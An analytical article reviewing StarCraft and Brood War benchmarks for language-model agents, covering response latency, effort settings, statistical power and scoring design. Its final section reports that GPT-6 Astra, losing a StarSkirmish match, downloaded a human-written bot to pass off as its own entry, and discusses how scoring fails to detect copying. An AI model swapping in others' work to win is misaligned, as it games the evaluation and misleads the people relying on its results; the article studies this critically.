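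On Simple64 at level 2, SEMA compared with other systems as follows:

| System | Win rate | Tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single language model | 69% | 13,300 |
| TextStarCraft II agent | 81% | 15,600 |
| HIMA, an earlier multi-agent system | 85% | 11,800 |
| SEMA | 100% | 2,900 |

SEMA replied in 0.5 to 1.0 seconds, compared with roughly 1.5 to 2 seconds for the other language-model systems. Ma and colleagues report playing 50 games per map, but the number may have varied, because an 85% win rate isn't possible in exactly 50 games.

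They argue that speed is the foundation of good play, because slow orders reach units that have already moved or died. This is plausible if the game keeps running while the model replies, as their description implies, but their own ablations show that speed is not the only factor. Without pruning, the win rate on this map fell to 75% and the response time rose from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds. Without the agent that reviews finished games, the win rate fell to 72%, even though replies took only 0.7 seconds. Removing the pruning also changes what the model reads, not just how fast it answers. Running both versions with the game paused during replies would separate the two effects.

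SEMA's full games used only levels 1 and 2, where there is little room for improvement. GPT-4o mini had already won all 24 of its games at those levels on the same map with easy control and easy build, though the game apparently waited for the model to respond. SEMA's results are good evidence that a much shorter observation can be enough to beat weak opponents, but they can't show whether the shorter observation leaves out information a player needs at level 6.

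### A false error message

The harness can also give the model wrong information. A reader of *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* noticed this entry in a TextStarCraft II game log: "Action failed: BUILD ASSIMILATOR, Reason: No Pylon available". The Assimilator, the Protoss gas building, is one of the few Protoss buildings that don't need a Pylon. The reader suspected that the software applied the general rule and missed the exception. The post's author agreed, contacted the developers of TextStarCraft II and planned to submit a correction and run a few tests.

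The reader thought the error very unlikely to have affected the post's conclusions. If the model built Pylons unnecessarily before Assimilators, it would do so at every response speed, so the comparison between speeds would still hold. The author also expected little change in the win rates.

Both expectations seem reasonable. Protoss players need an early Pylon anyway, to raise their population limit and power their first Gateway, so the false rule should delay gas gathering only briefly, if at all. It would matter even less with the expert prompt, which forbids gas buildings until there are 25 workers, because the player almost certainly has a Pylon by then.

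The argument is weaker for comparisons between models, because one model might follow the false message and wait, while another might apply the real rule and try again. A model with accurate knowledge of the game could have recovered if the order failed for another reason and only the explanation was wrong, but not if the software refused a legal order. An agent that saves lessons from its games could store the false rule and follow it in every later game, and its designers might then mistake a fault in the harness for a gap in the model's knowledge.

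## Brood War in 2026: playing live and writing a bot

Two recent tests use models from 2026 and the original StarCraft with its 1998 expansion, *Brood War*. In Brood War Bench, a model plays live, and the game keeps running while it decides what to do. In StarSkirmish, a model has one hour to write a bot, a program that then plays without the model's help, much like the scripts for small battles. OpenAI's Astra models lead both tests. Results in live play depend heavily on how fast a model replies, while StarSkirmish mostly tests programming.

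### 171 matches against the clock

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* grew out of a version of the game that people could play only by instructing an agent. Some friends with almost no StarCraft experience did surprisingly well at it. They told him they had done little except ask their agent to attack, and the agent had built a small army and attacked by itself. He then had agents play each other without people, in 171 matches between OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models.

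Some models entered at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. "Codex" in the table is OpenAI's coding agent, through which its models played. These are the ten best systems:

| System | Won–lost | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Astra, extra-high effort | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Codex Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
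| Codex Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, extra-high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| Codex 5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| Codex 5.6 Terra, extra-high | 9–9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |

The numbers fit a tournament in which each of 19 systems played every other system once, since 19 × 18 / 2 = 171. If so, the result for each pair comes from a single game. The matches also include all three races, and one game can't balance an advantage that one race may have over another.

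Swerdlow found that no model got beyond beginner level, so a perfect record against the other models doesn't mean strong play. He expects that a beginner could have won every game with a "photon rush", an early attack that uses Photon Cannons built near the enemy's base. The table has no human player or scripted opponent to confirm this, but the agents' low worker counts support his view. Five minutes into a game, Astra had about 15 workers on average, Fable 17 and Grok 4.6 only 7. At the game's usual speed, one main building can finish a worker about every 13 seconds, so a player who starts with four workers and never stops production could have about 27 by then. Some of the agents' missing workers may have been built and then died.

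The OpenAI agents were best at disruption, often sending a Probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. They were much worse at sustained production, and sent one or two basic units at a time into defended bases. One cause was that Codex often split the economy, army production and army control among separate subagents that exchanged little information. The army-control subagent sent each new unit straight into battle, without information about the larger force the others were planning. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex in other games, it planned its attacks much better and its subagents worked together. The agents in LLM-PySC2 had similar trouble with coordination, but they were older models and could not choose how to divide the army.

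Claude Fable played more ambitiously, usually building up its economy and moving on to advanced units. It won some games this way, including one with Mutalisks, but in another Claude Opus 5 overran it before its advanced buildings had produced an army.

### How thinking time enters the score

In Brood War Bench, the enemy keeps gathering, building and attacking while a model thinks, and the model gives no orders in the meantime.

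The Probe attacks were effective largely for this reason. A single Probe does little damage, but the opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. An agent that thinks for 40 seconds with no workers queued produces about three fewer workers than it could have, which sets back its economy even if it then handles the Probe well.

According to Swerdlow, older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models were much better at accounting for this delay, though they sometimes made the same mistake. All ten systems in the table took 8 to 26 actions a minute, compared with 30 to 300 for people playing StarCraft II.

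A low action rate isn't always due to slow reasoning. In one game, Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit. Its log has 11,138 reasoning tokens for the whole game. At 50 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a current model, generating them would take less than four minutes. If the log is complete, most of the 43 minutes was spent on something else, such as waiting for a reply from the server or not asking for a new observation. Swerdlow describes the Grok games as failures to keep observing and acting, which fits the token count better than slow reasoning does.

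The win rate therefore depends on the quality of a model's decisions, the length of its reasoning, how promptly the agent asks for its next observation, and the speed of the company's servers. The same model could win more games next month on faster hardware. Including all of these factors makes sense when choosing an agent for a task with real deadlines, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model understands the game.

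Acting faster wasn't enough to win more games either. Luna at low effort made nearly twice as many actions per minute as Astra at extra-high effort but won half as many games.

### Comparing the effort settings

Astra won more games at higher effort, with 14 wins at low, 16 at medium and 18 at extra-high. Sol won 12, 13 and 11 at the same settings. Swerdlow suggests that time lost to thinking may explain why some lower settings did better.

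That is a reasonable hypothesis, but 18 games per system are too few to test it. If Sol were equally good at medium and extra-high effort, a gap of at least two wins would occur about 72% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 61% from one of 72% would take about 280 games at each setting. Astra's rise from 14 to 18 wins is more suggestive, but a gap that wide would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. Even Astra's perfect record is compatible with a true win rate of 82% against these opponents.

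Astra also played against itself at different effort settings, so the records for those settings aren't independent. At extra-high effort it beat every opponent, including Astra at medium and low effort, which accounts for one of the two medium-effort losses and one of the four low-effort losses.

Costs differ more clearly. Astra cost twice as much per game at low effort as at extra-high effort, and Sol cost nearly three times as much. Astra's cost is almost proportional to its number of actions per minute, probably because an agent has to reread the game state each time it acts, so many quick decisions can cost more than a few long ones. Differences in game length may also contribute.

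As with SEMA, replaying the same pairings with the game paused during each reply would separate the benefit of extra reasoning from the harm caused by the delay.

### The same shooter with and without a pause

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *ROAR*, a simple shooter for models that take both images and text. They list LLM-PySC2 among the turn-based benchmarks, which is further evidence that the game in LLM-PySC2 waits for the model.

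In ROAR's cooperative level, four agents have five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The game either waits for every agent at each step or moves on by itself every 250 or 40 milliseconds. Each model played the level with 20 different random seeds, with its extended thinking mode switched off. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Player | Typical reply time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
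|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based bot | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini scores more than three times as high as the Qwen model when the game waits for each response, but Qwen does better when the game runs in 40-millisecond steps without waiting. The rule-based bot, which responds almost instantly, beats every language model under that second condition.

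Part of the fall comes from a design choice in the harness. When an agent has no new action ready, its character does nothing, and an action seems to last for only one step. At 3.2 seconds per reply, Gemini can make about 93 decisions in five minutes. With 40-millisecond steps, its character would then be active for

$$93 \times 0.04 \approx 3.7 \text{ seconds}$$

of the 300. With 250-millisecond steps, it would be active for about 23 seconds. A slow model therefore has two handicaps, because its decisions are out of date and its character stands still between them. StarCraft is more forgiving, since a worker keeps mining and an army keeps marching until they receive another order. Repeating the last action by default in ROAR would show how much of the loss is due to the standing still.

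When agents compete, delay also changes the scores of players it doesn't hinder. In ROAR's competitive level, where four agents fight until one is left, a player that chose actions at random scored 0.09 when the game waited for the agents and 0.12 with 40-millisecond steps, because its opponents played worse. Win rates in Brood War Bench also depend on the opponents, so a model could rank higher because its rivals were slow.

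Wang and colleagues also gave agents a memory and several steps of reasoning before each action, which raised Gemini's typical reply time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. Gemini's cooperative score improved when the game waited for its replies, rose only slightly with 250-millisecond steps, and fell with 40-millisecond steps. The score of the much faster Qwen 3.5 9B still rose from 0.00 to 0.05 with 250-millisecond steps. More reasoning can evidently help one model and hurt another in the same task, depending on how long it takes.

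They also tested central control, where one model sees what all four characters see and commands them all. This is close to the control experiment that LLM-PySC2's task 5 lacks. Central control helped when the game paused for the model's reply, though Qwen 3.5 9B gained only from 0.06 to 0.07, well within the margin of error. Replies took at least one and a half times as long, and with 40-millisecond steps little or no benefit remained.

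### One hour to write a bot

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour of wall-clock time to write a Protoss bot in C++, which then plays in the model's place. The finished bot can react many times a second, however slowly the model thinks. But time the model spends planning comes out of the same hour, which leaves less time for practice games.

McPheeters (2026) describes the second version of the test in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, published on October 15. Each model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, a program for simulating fights and another for analyzing maps. It can compile its bot, play practice games and read reports on them. Whatever is in the bot's folder at the end of the hour is the entry, so a model that is halfway through a change when time runs out may submit a bot that doesn't compile.

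Practice opponents come in five tiers. Tier D contains the demonstration bots, and tiers C and B each contain three mid-ranked bots written by people. Tier A has BananaBrain and Locutus, and tier S has Stardust and PurpleWave.

All games are Protoss against Protoss on one of three maps. A bot wins by destroying all of its opponent's buildings. If neither bot has done so after 86,400 frames (an hour of game time), the one with more points for destroyed units and buildings wins. This second rule rewards a bot for destroying more than it loses, but doesn't count the units and buildings it still has. A bot with the larger army and the stronger economy would lose on points if it had destroyed less, and a bot that was ahead on points could protect its lead by avoiding battle. Counting wins on points separately would show whether bots were winning this way.

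Each model writes five bots in separate runs, and each bot plays each of the 13 opponents 18 times, for a total of 234 games. The model's score is the average win rate of its five bots. GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, but Sol cost only a little more than a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39.

These scores include games against the three demonstration bots. A bot that always beat those three and always lost to the other ten would score 23 (3/13). If Claude Opus 5.5's bots always beat the demonstration bots, a score of 38 would mean they won about 19% of their games against the other ten, which people wrote for competition.

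Astra's bots won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, the best of those ten. McPheeters points out that the one-hour limit is part of the reason and that real bot tournaments are considerably harder than these three maps. People have had years to improve some of the opposing bots, so the result doesn't show that the models are worse programmers than people would be in the same hour. Giving human programmers one hour and the same tools would test that directly.

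### Practice and luck

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Some of the lowest-scoring models rarely or never played them. Practising against strong opponents may improve a bot, but a better programmer may also be quicker to build a bot that can benefit from such games. Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. An experiment that assigned practice opponents, instead of letting the model choose them, could settle whether the practice itself raises scores.

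Separate runs of one model also gave different results. Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 points for Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. With 234 games per bot and a true win rate near 38%, luck alone could put the best and worst of five equally good bots about 7 points apart. The differences between Opus 5.5's bots may therefore be mostly luck, while Argon's probably reflect real differences between its programs. This makes Argon's average less certain, and its third place could easily change in a rerun.

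What the test measures is also uncertain. McPheeters reports that scores correlate only weakly with a widely used index of general model ability (rank correlation 0.26) but do follow results on difficult C++ programming problems, which makes sense for a test of writing bots. But with only nine models, the true correlation with general ability could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so general ability may matter more than it appears to.

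### Why the two versions have different numbers

The first version, from September 26, had Astra and Opus 5.5 roughly level at the top. In the second, Astra led clearly and Opus 5.5 was in the group behind Sol. Several things changed in the three weeks between them:

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The same one for every model | Each company's own coding tool |
| Effort setting | High | Maximum, except high for Gemini 4 Argon |
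| Opponents | All other entrants, including other models' bots | 13 fixed bots |
| Bots written by people for competition | 9 | 10 |
| Score | Rescaled from Elo ratings | Plain win rate |

The two scales have different zero points and different tops. Version 0.1 uses each model's Elo rating $R$ to estimate $G(R)$, its expected win rate against twelve reference bots, and then rescales it:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{G(R) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}{G(R_{\text{Stardust}}) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}.$$

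The weakest demonstration bot gets 0 and Stardust gets 100. Suppose that their expected win rates are 15% and 90%. These are invented figures. A model with an expected win rate of 40% would then score

$$100 \times \frac{40 - 15}{90 - 15} \approx 33$$

in version 0.1, although a 40% win rate gives 40 in version 0.2. A model whose score went from 33 to 40 might not have improved at all.

Converting the scores to a common scale wouldn't explain the change in ranking, because the harness and the effort setting changed together. Opus 5.5 may have lost ground because maximum effort used too much of its hour, because Astra gained more from its company's own tool, or by chance in five runs. Running both models in both harnesses at both settings would separate these causes. The plain win rate against fixed opponents makes future comparisons easier, because McPheeters can add a new model without replaying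 the others' games or changing their scores.

### GPT-6 Astra and the borrowed bot

Between the two versions, Astra tried to win a StarSkirmish match with a bot that a person had created, PC Gamer reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026). The match, on October 2, also involved Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, another bot written by a person. Astra's own bot was doing badly. The model downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and tried to use it instead, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026).

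People noticed the download because the match was public. One viewer, Rod Breslau, posted about it while watching. McPheeters announced the same day that he was restoring Astra's earlier code, so that Stardust wouldn't contaminate it, and letting the model continue rather than disqualifying it.

How Astra did afterwards is less clear. Kotzer reports that within hours McPheeters said it could beat top-tier bots. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a post from two days later in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid losing 1,000 games to nil. It also quotes his later reply that it could not. McPheeters doesn't name the opponent in the quoted posts, so the two reports may concern different games.

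IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate about whether the attempted bot swap was cheating, problem-solving or an unexpected way of pursuing the objective. Kicevski (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that the task was to build a bot rather than import a finished one. By that standard the swap broke the terms of the contest, whatever led the model to do it. Whether Astra knowingly broke a rule depends on its instructions about using other people's code. The download is poor evidence for the frustration that the headlines attribute to the model.

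The victory condition does not guard against copying, because the game checks whose buildings are still standing, not whether the model wrote the winning program or downloaded it. Under version 0.1's scoring, a perfect copy of Stardust would be expected to get about 100 points, the score of the strongest bot in the field. The stronger the copied bot, the more the score would overstate the model's skill.

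Version 0.2 gives the models no internet access, which prevents a repeat of the download, but a model could still reproduce code that it saw in training. The results suggest that none of Astra's five entries was a working copy of Stardust. Such a copy should win about half its games against Stardust and at least half against the other two leading bots, so even one would probably have raised the five entries' average against those three opponents to 10% or more. The average was 7%. This doesn't rule out copies of weaker bots or of smaller pieces of code.

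Those cases are harder to judge because some reuse is legitimate. StarSkirmish supplies libraries and the source code of the demonstration bots, and human programmers borrow from each other. The organizers would have to state which code a model may reuse, then compare its final program with known bots and read the log of how the model wrote it. They could also change the game slightly, for example by giving one unit a shorter range, and allow the model another hour to adapt its bot. A model that understood its program should find the parts that depended on the old range, while one that had only copied them would first have to work out what they did.
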